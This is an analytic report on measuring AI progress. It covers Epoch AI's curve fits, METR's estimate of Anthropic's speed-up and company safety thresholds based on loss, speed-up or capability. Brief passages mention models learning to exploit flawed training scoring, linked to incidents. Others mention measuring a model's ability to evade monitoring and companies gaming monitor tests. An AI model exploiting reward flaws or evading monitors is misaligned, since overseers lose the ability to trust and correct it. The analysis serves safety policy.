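| Piecewise line | One line with at most one bend | One change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Pace rises by the same amount every year |
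| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Continuing speed-up |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite score at the date *t*₀ |

The method, called expanding-window validation, tests how well each curve fitted to earlier scores predicts later ones. For ECI, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to scores up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with all later scores. It then added one score at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the comparison each time, until it reached the end of the record. For the other measures, the first cutoff ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML.

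Epoch AI chose its main criterion in advance, the average error over the next six months, so it could not pick the forecasting period that suited a favoured curve. It also ran the test on four versions of the data: record-setting models, the main numbered releases from three companies, the best score available each day, and daily values along lines drawn between the records. The last version prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

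ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split predicted best across the three measures, but several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The curves that did well can give very different forecasts, because a quadratic curve speeds up steadily while a hyperbolic one reaches infinity on a fixed date.

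So many curves survived partly because Epoch AI set a low bar for keeping them. It removed one model at a time and kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 15 models, one trial is about 7% of the total, so a curve could survive by beating the winner in just one.

The three positive results are also less independent than they look, because many of the same models appear in all three measures and, as Epoch AI notes, the measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. The test also cannot identify which feature of reasoning models mattered, because within the same few months developers expanded reinforcement learning, began training models to write out their reasoning, and gave them more computing power for each answer.

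### Why WeirdML showed no break

On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best. One of Epoch AI's two explanations is that the benchmark gives models few attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the speed-up was real but did not extend to this kind of work.

The other explanation is that the record is too short. It covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the earlier slope is very uncertain. Suppose six models are spread evenly over one year, each with a random error of three points. The standard error of their slope is 3.6 points a year, so a true pace of 7 could look like 14 or zero. Spreading the same six models over two years would halve the error.

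Researchers could test the two explanations separately. Running more models from 2022 and 2023 on WeirdML would lengthen the early record and might reveal a break that is now too faint to detect. Rerunning the whole series with tools and more attempts would show whether the restrictions hide the speed-up. Until someone runs one of these tests, WeirdML is only weak evidence that the 2024 speed-up was narrow.

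### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The next disputed break concerns a single company, Anthropic, which METR assessed from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR depends on donations and does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

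METR judged that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The narrower AECI estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes reports that other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval does not cover the choice of method, since under at least one analysis there was hardly any speed-up.

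The result does not seem to reflect METR's expectations. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders can check the AECI estimate against published scores, but they can't check the rest of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and could refuse METR's requests, although METR could state its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Readers therefore have to treat the broader judgement partly as expert testimony.

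### The effect of unreleased models

Anthropic uses models internally before releasing them, so a chart of public models is always somewhat out of date. Lifland (2026) noticed in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic had published an AECI score of 186.3 for an internal model, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At the recent AECI trend of 29 points a year, this 6.9-point gap is about three months of progress. A reader replied that 186.3 was on trend, because continuing the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have given 185 by mid-November.

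According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 times to 1.9. That change is small relative to the confidence interval. The internal models are more useful for determining the shape of the trend. The later internal scores are too high to fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz argues that someone could still claim that pattern if they had only the public models.

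Some speed-up is visible even without unreleased models, contrary to what the forecaster Peter Wildeford says in a comment Mowshowitz quotes. The earlier estimate was already 1.7 times, and nostalgebraist found Anthropic's break in ordinary ECI scores.

Mixing public and internal models can also make steady progress appear to speed up. Suppose a company's models improve by 16 points a year, and it releases each one three months after finishing it. Its public models score 150, 158 and 166 at six-month intervals. On the day of the third release, it already has an internal model that scores 170. If an analyst adds only that internal model to the chart, the gain over the last six months becomes 12 points instead of 8, and the pace seems to rise from 16 points a year to 24. Over the full year, the pace appears to be 20 points a year.

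A distortion of that size could explain the whole difference between 1.7 and 1.9, but not the 1.7 itself. Analysts can avoid the distortion by dating every model from the end of its training, whether or not the company has released it.

### One speed-up at each company

According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's doubling of pace in late 2025 was a delayed version of OpenAI's doubling in 2024. Each company's progress followed a nearly straight line before its speed-up and a nearly straight, steeper one after. OpenAI's speed-up put it in the lead, so for a while the industry's frontier was OpenAI's trend. Anthropic later sped up too, caught up with OpenAI and took the lead.

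Epoch AI's scores from late 2025 allow a rough check of the first part of this account. The table gives the average gain in ECI points per year between pairs of models.

| Company | Up to mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.5 (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o) | 15.0 (GPT-4o to GPT-5.2) |
| Anthropic | 11.5 (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 13.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5) |

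OpenAI's pace more than tripled, while Anthropic's rose by about a fifth. The early figure for Anthropic is very uncertain because Claude 2's confidence interval, 106 to 125.5, allows any pace from 5 to 25 points a year. Still, the scores fit the claim that the 2024 break came mainly from OpenAI.

Anthropic's ECI score then rose from 149.9 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 173 with Claude Fable 5.2 about a year later. That is roughly 24 points a year, 1.7 times its previous pace. The industry's record rose from 154 to 173 over much the same period, only about a fifth faster than before. The 173 is Epoch AI's score in early December, reported in a comment under Lifland's post, and is a point lower than in November. These comparisons use two editions of ECI, so refitting may account for a few points of the gains.

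METR's own figures show the same pattern. Its estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' inflated scores could make the industry's earlier progress look too fast and its speed-up too small.

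The frontier clearly sped up in 2024, but the evidence for a second acceleration in 2026 is much weaker. The public indices, including the one from Kinniment and colleagues, show nothing like the change at Anthropic. This could soon be different, because if Anthropic stays ahead and keeps gaining 24 points a year, the frontier will rise at that rate too.

nostalgebraist attributes Anthropic's break to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the company may have expanded later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's break in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak, so a doubling can clearly happen without it. The timing is a difficulty for this explanation, however. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend steepened. nostalgebraist's account works only if the scale of the reinforcement learning mattered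 more than its introduction.

### A jump, a steeper trend, or both

Another reading comes from dprkay, who thinks Anthropic's scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose score divided observers in spring 2026. dprkay thinks the scores then rose faster than before, but that the speedup was smaller than METR's 1.9 times. The table shows why these possibilities are hard to tell apart. It lists how many points a company's best model would score above the company's old trend of 15 points a year.

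| Months after the change | Jump of 7 points, pace unchanged | No jump, pace doubles | Jump of 4 points, pace 1.6 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 12 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| 24 | 7 | 30 | 22 |

After six months, all three are within about two points of one another. After a year, the jump alone is clearly distinguishable from the other two, which still differ by only two points. METR and dprkay agree that a jump alone does not fit, but resolving the remaining disagreement may take another year of scores.

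dprkay's slope also depends on assumptions about timing. AI assistance would need time to affect the next models, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper trend ten weeks after Mythos Preview, which raised the slope from 1.63 times the old one to 1.69. A line through Anthropic's Opus models gave a recent pace of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. Both cannot continue for long, since the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos outputs, and warns that the error bars are wide enough for all of these patterns to be noise.

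Treating a jump as a trend can produce extreme forecasts. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, converted the model's gain into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months. Starting from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 87 hours. In November, METR's highest measurement for a public model was 27 hours, on harder tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but nothing since has supported a doubling time of less than a month.

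### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, but calls this substantially uncertain. It had no decisive evidence about AI's contribution, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

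Anthropic has a safety threshold that depends partly on the cause of any speed-up in progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning level.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help for the pace of progress to double. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each contributed half of the old pace, and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times for this speedup in methods.

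Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's best guess is about ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff gave figures as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR put little weight on these because the staff had not thought about them for long.

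Other estimates of AI's help are far lower. A METR researcher inferred from Anthropic's code output that its researchers had become more than twice as productive, and OpenAI's researchers put the gain from their agents at about 1.7 times. In Cotra's simple model, two to three times as much labour would explain only about 20% to 40% of a doubling in the pace of progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Explaining 80% would take nearly seven times as much labour. For METR's attribution to hold, either AI must help much more than these estimates suggest, or labour must matter more than it does in Cotra's model.

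*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's records also count against METR's attribution. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too. OpenAI researchers' use of AI rose about tenfold between July and November, but the number of experiments per researcher levelled off. The number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, though, because researchers who are short of computing power might run no more experiments than before and still choose better ones.

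METR thinks that factors other than AI helped cause the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI explains most of it now. If the pace doubled in October 2025 and then stayed constant, those other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. dprkay prefers an account that avoids this coincidence, in which Anthropic was moving about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace.

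Several other causes are possible. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up happened because reinforcement learning made progress easier, not because companies put more effort into research. dprkay notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

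The main explanations lead to different expectations for 2027.

| Explanation | Anthropic's pace | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Stays fast or rises further | Speed up as their agents become as useful |
| Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning late | Stays level, then slows | Companies that expanded it earlier show no second break |
| Mythos brought a jump in model size | Falls back towards the old pace | Jump when they train models of similar size |

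*METR Time Horizons* forecast that the slowdown in the second row would come when reinforcement learning used a large share of computing power. dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again.

Anthropic's pace alone may not be enough to identify the cause. AI could be contributing more every month while ideas get harder to find at the same rate, and progress would still follow a straight line. Data on each model's training inputs would be more informative. If Anthropic published each model's AECI score, the date its training ended, and the computing power used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, outsiders could check whether Mythos Preview was on the company's usual compute trend and whether the break coincided with a large expansion of reinforcement learning. Figures for models more than a year old would cover the period before and around the break, and would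 reveal less to competitors than current ones.

A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by randomly assigning some research projects to use only year-old models for a few months, then comparing how much each project improved training methods. Even a clear result would only show how much newer models helped individual projects. To work out the effect on its overall progress, the company would still need to estimate how far computing power limits that progress.

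## Measures written into safety rules and development limits

A measure of AI progress can inform judgement, trigger a duty or set a limit. Central bankers use core inflation to inform their judgement alongside other evidence, and no action follows automatically. A measure triggers a duty if a company must act once the reading passes a fixed value, for example by publishing a risk report or adding safeguards. A limit is stricter, because the company may not pass the value until it has met some condition.

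*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR catalogue of 12 AI company safety policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

Measurement errors do more harm when a measure triggers a duty than when it only informs judgement, and more still when it sets a limit. Suppose a company's models are improving at 1.8 times their old pace, and the estimate of that pace has a standard error of 0.3. There is a one-in-four chance that the estimate will be 2 or more. If the estimate only informs judgement, people can weigh it against other evidence, and the error does little harm. If a reading of 2 triggers a duty, the company has a one-in-four chance of doing unnecessary safety work. If 2 is a limit, it has the same chance of halting an expensive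 project unnecessarily.

Errors in the other direction can be worse. If the true pace is 2.2, the estimate has a one-in-four chance of falling below 2, in which case people who rely on the limit will think it is protecting them when it isn't.

Writing a measure into a rule gives companies more incentive to manipulate it. A company gains little by distorting a number that outsiders only read, but if the number determines whether the company can train its next model, keeping it just within the limit could avoid months of delay.

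### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, in work on monetary policy. Goodhart's law states that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote a better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's wording is more precise because it concerns a relationship between two quantities that held while nobody had a reason to disturb it.

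Among models trained in similar ways, lower pretraining loss has gone with greater ability. Suppose companies agree not to train any model whose loss on held-out code is below 0.70, and one company's next model would reach 0.69. The company could move some of the code it trains on from pretraining to a later stage. The base model would then predict code less well, and its loss of perhaps 0.72 would be within the limit. The finished model would still have learned from the same code and could be just as capable. Once companies did this, loss would be a worse guide to ability.

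How badly a measure fails depends on how cheaply a company can change the reading without changing the thing it stands for.

### Company thresholds on the speed of progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety thresholds that depend on how much AI speeds up AI progress. The table summarises the versions Anterola and colleagues compared.

| Framework | Speed-up required | Compared with | Duration |
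|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 2 times | The pace expected without significant help from AI | One year |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 5 times | The pace in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automated research, rather than hiring or extra computing power, plausibly caused much of the doubling. In the company's example, a normal year triples both training compute and the efficiency of training methods, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may raise the pace by much less.

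A model crosses OpenAI's threshold if it brings about a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. That might be as little as four weeks. Google DeepMind's threshold has no number, so outsiders would struggle to show that the company had crossed it.

Anterola and colleagues show that the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress. Suppose the old pace was 16 points a year on a capability index. At twice that pace, a company gains 32 points in a year instead of 16. At five times that pace, it gains 20 points in three months instead of 4. The extra progress is 16 points in both cases.

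The match depends on reading "several months" as three and on assuming that both companies start from the same baseline pace. The second assumption is doubtful, because Anthropic's policy used to give 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, while OpenAI's baseline is 2024 alone. Epoch AI puts the industry's progress at 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. If those were the baselines for Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, OpenAI's threshold would require nearly twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

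### A common threshold based on ECI

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold that applies to every company and that outsiders can check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they recommend thresholds based on expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They don't think anyone can yet do that calculation for automated AI research, because it has no precedent, so they propose a threshold based on the rate of progress instead. A company crosses it when AI makes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

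To apply this threshold, an evaluator needs an index that goes back far enough to show a trend and is not close to saturation. The researchers chose ECI over METR's time horizons because by May 2026 the best models could already complete all but a few of METR's tasks. They argue that the index only has to capture how fast ability changes, not its level. That makes the choice easier to defend, although an index can still give the wrong rate if it leaves out work at which AI is improving more slowly.

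The evaluator then fits a line to one company's scores over a fixed period. Its slope, *r*₀, is the baseline pace. For each new record-setting model from that company, the evaluator calculates:

*r* = (new score − earlier score)/(time between the two releases)

The company crosses the threshold if *r*/*r*₀ is at least 5 and the releases are at least three months apart. If the company releases models more often than that, the evaluator compares the new model with an older one.

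Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored 161 points on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year. The researchers' baseline was the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16.4 points a year. The ratio is therefore 2.7, below the threshold of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it. Comparing Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before it, gives a ratio of 3.3.

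The example is approximate because the researchers read the scores off a chart and their baseline joins two models instead of fitting a line to many. But an error of a point or two would not bring the ratio anywhere near 5.

A common threshold of five is very high. A company that worked at four times its old pace for a year would not cross it, even though it would make three extra years of progress, three times as much as Anthropic's threshold requires. The researchers deliberately chose the least demanding threshold as a minimum that all three companies had in effect already accepted, and any company can adopt a stricter one.

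The formula also gives companies a reason to delay releases. If Mythos Preview had scored 176, a gain of 31 points in 134 days, the ratio would have been 5.2. If Anthropic had then released it 30 days later, the ratio would have been 4.2. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models from when they become available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits if companies delay releases to stay below the threshold.

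The test also detects a speed-up late. A new model can't have helped develop itself, so the measured gain reflects help from earlier models. By the time a company crosses the threshold, it already has a more capable model to use in its research.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline period because a moving one can hide a large speed-up, such as a company's pace rising by half every year.

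| Year | Points gained | Compared with year 1 | Compared with the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 22.5 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 33.8 | 3.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 50.6 | 5.1 times | 1.5 times |

With year 1 as a fixed baseline, the company's pace doubles by year 3 and reaches five times the baseline in year 5. If the baseline is always the previous year, the ratio stays at 1.5 and never reaches a twofold or fivefold threshold. Over the five years, the company's models gain 132 points instead of the 50 they would have gained at the original pace.

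A moving baseline is still useful for detecting a recent change, much as a central bank checks whether inflation has risen since last year. But it is a poor basis for a safety threshold if the danger comes from total progress exceeding what safeguards can handle.

Comparing progress with a fixed baseline does not show why the pace has changed. A threshold set at twice the baseline pace, regardless of cause, could have come close to being met in 2024, when the industry's pace nearly doubled with little help from AI. Anthropic avoids this by adding a condition about the cause, but someone must judge whether that condition is met, because no benchmark can determine it. Anterola and colleagues think faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because it brings cyberattacks, biological threats and job losses closer.

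### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold in July 2026. According to Cotra, the threshold now requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, caused the doubling.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She bases this on METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace and of how much of its speed-up came from AI. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic is slightly more cautious, and said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

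The difference between the two positions is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's estimate from AECI is 1.9 times, just below the threshold of 2, and its confidence interval extends well to either side of the threshold. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR's conclusion concerns well-specified tasks and, as Lorica points out, may not apply to more complex work. If progress on such work has sped up less, the overall figure could be below 2 even if METR is right about the tasks it measured.

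The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an earlier average, whereas Anthropic's July wording refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had sustained a pace 10% above that average, the doubling would be a speed-up of 1.8 times when measured against the faster pace.

The answer also depends on how the threshold treats speedup from causes other than AI. Suppose Anthropic's pace has risen from 10 points a year to 20. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, the pace would have been 12 points a year without it. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (20 ÷ 12). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrive at 1.7 from METR's estimates.

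In this example, Anthropic meets the threshold under the July wording, because 20 is twice the old pace and AI plausibly caused most of the rise. It does not meet the threshold under the April wording, which compared progress with the pace expected without significant help from AI, because that pace is 12 and 20 is less than twice 12. If AI still caused 80% of the rise, Anthropic would have to reach about 27 points a year to cross the April threshold.

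The threshold is meant to warn of danger in advance, so crossing it would not mean that a catastrophe was close. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, even though the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

METR had found more serious faults in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. It also found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. Such errors matter more when a company decides for itself whether it has triggered its own duties.

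### The case for a limit based on loss

Pachocki proposed a limit, based on loss and other measurements, that no company would cross until its monitoring of AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Pachocki later told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Loss has several advantages as a measure for setting limits. Developers can forecast it before a training run, so a company could plan to stop short of a limit instead of discovering afterwards that it had crossed it. They can also measure it before reinforcement learning turns the base model into an agent. OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019, so it can compare new models with a long record.

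Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss also accounts for gains in training efficiency. As training becomes more efficient, a company can build a more capable model with the same compute, so a compute limit gradually becomes looser. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute for this reason. Cotra calls loss a natural measure to base limits on.

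A loss limit could slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov's study of open-weight models found that capability at a fixed loss improved about half as fast as the frontier. If the same were true of the leading companies, a binding limit would cut the ECI frontier's recent pace from 17 points a year to about 9. A ten-point gain would then take about 14 months instead of seven, giving safety researchers more time to prepare. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a loss limit could bring, because companies would probably work harder to improve models in other ways.

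A limit of 0.70 would mean something different at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they test on different code. An outside body could make the limits comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text and correcting for differences between tokenizers. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine to begin without comparable numbers, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most at first.

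The monitoring milestone also needs its own measure. A company that wanted to continue could game that measure instead of the loss, for example by testing its monitors only on behaviour they catch easily.

Companies can also pause without a numerical limit. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, described the pause in an essay that named no outside body to verify such commitments.

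### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks loss has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit. Most obviously, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. This is a strong objection to using loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's full proposal, which includes other measurements.

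Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate loss with almost no downside. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a company could change how it trains a model to make its loss look worse without weakening it.

Companies could deliberately worsen a model's benchmark scores as well as its loss. But making a finished model worse would usually lose them sales, because customers would notice. Evaluators can also rerun the benchmarks on the product that customers use. Customers never use the base model, so a company would lose no sales by making it look worse, and outside evaluators would have to inspect the training process to detect the trick.

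Kaplan also objects that a loss limit could make AI more dangerous. If companies can't improve pretraining, they may put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause unintended behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in training environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

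That evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but not that a loss limit would make it go wrong more often. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to expand reinforcement learning, so a loss limit would add to the risk only if it made them expand it further or more hastily. A limit that also covered the capability of finished models would give them less incentive to do so.

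### Using several measures

Kaplan would keep measuring loss but also measure a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Each measure can catch problems that another misses. If a company held its loss steady while expanding reinforcement learning, the measure of overall capability would still rise. A model good at evading monitors would raise concern even if its general ability was unremarkable.

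The companies would still have to decide how to combine the measures. Suppose a limit uses three measures with independent errors, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real danger.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if any one measure passes its limit | 27% | 99% |
| Stop only if all three pass | 0.1% | 51% |

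The stricter rule catches almost every danger but stops safe projects more than a quarter of the time. It is also harder to game, because a company would have to manipulate all three measures to continue, rather than just one under the looser rule. In practice, the measures' errors would overlap because loss and overall capability both depend on pretraining, so adding measures would help less than the table suggests.

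One compromise is to let any single measure trigger an outside review and stop development only if the review confirms the danger. The reviewers could look for faulty tests or manipulation before a false alarm stopped development.

### What governments use

Several important government rules use levels of harm or computing power, not a rate of progress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company whose models began improving five times as fast would meet that definition only if the faster progress led to a model that posed such a risk.

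The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This input-based threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't account for better training methods that produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

International commitments leave more of the choice to companies. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, so they could end up with three different definitions of accelerated research. Altman has linked the loss proposal to the White House Accords, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. He thinks discussing perplexity could further those goals.

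The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, and in December 2025 it reported that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute published the figure to inform policymakers, and the figure did not by itself create any duty for AI companies.

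## Choosing a measure for a given decision

People making different decisions can reasonably follow different measures of AI progress. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know when models will reach a dangerous level of skill, while a ministry planning for job losses needs to know how quickly AI is taking over ordinary work. Advice on which measure to follow falls roughly into four positions: using the broadest index, using the measure closest to the mechanism behind the feared harm, using a narrow test for each danger, or combining several measures by a stated rule.

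### Four positions

The broadest index is useful because nobody knows which ability will cause the next problem, and a measure covering many abilities is less likely to miss it. Pooling also reduces noise, which is why ECI tracked METR's time horizons more closely than most single benchmarks did. But a broad index dilutes a change in any one ability. Suppose agentic coding has a quarter of the weight, and its pace triples while everything else improves as before. The index then speeds up by only 50%. If only coding sped up, a regulator waiting for the index's pace to double would not act until coding was improving five times as fast as before.

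Todd's advice avoids this dilution. His main concern is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so he watches agentic coding, the skill he thinks matters most for starting one. If he could follow only one benchmark, he would choose METR's time horizon. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, gives the same advice to busy policymakers. Fox treats coding ability as a leading indicator of AI progress in general because AI research is largely software engineering.

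This position holds only if it has the mechanism right. If computing power or the choice of research ideas limits AI research, coding could improve dramatically while research barely sped up. Todd himself estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 14 hours, could automate less than half of researchers' work. That would less than double their productivity, even if the automated part took no time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect the generation and ranking of research ideas. Rising scores can show that automated research is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

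Supporters of narrow tests point out that dangers can arrive at different times. A company deciding whether to add protections against cyberattacks can test whether its model can carry one out. It doesn't need to know how fast AI in general is improving, or to choose a scale for capability. But narrow tests can quickly become too easy. Chan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Narrow tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

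Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research, and argue that each can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, a company might find that AI has a larger role in its most important research decisions and that more of the AI's work contains defects. Either change could be harmless by itself, but together they would be a serious warning.

When there are many measures, people can pick the one that suits them, so they need to decide in advance which measures to use and how to combine them. In spring 2026, Todd listed five indicators to check over the following three months, including Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon and the ECI scores of the next one or two major models, but he did not say what to conclude if the indicators disagreed.

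### Rules for combining measures

The answer can depend on which rule is used. The table gives five estimates of how much progress has sped up, each comparing a measure's recent pace with its own earlier pace. The periods differ slightly between estimates.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times |
| AECI | 1.9 times |
| METR's estimate including all developers | 1.4 times |
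| ECI frontier | 1.2 times |
| Time horizons (4.3-month to 3.6-month doubling) | 1.2 times |

Suppose a government has promised to act if progress doubles in pace.

| Rule | Result | Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.6 times | Yes |
| Median | 1.4 times | No |
| Fastest measure | 7.1 times | Yes |
| At least three measures show a doubling | One does | No |

The average depends almost entirely on OpenAI's loss. Other ways of fitting that curve give a speed-up of between four and ten times, so the average ranges from 1.9 to 3.1. The median stays at 1.4 throughout but, like median inflation, it can miss a large change in a single measure. If the AECI figure rose from 1.9 to 10, the median would still be 1.4.

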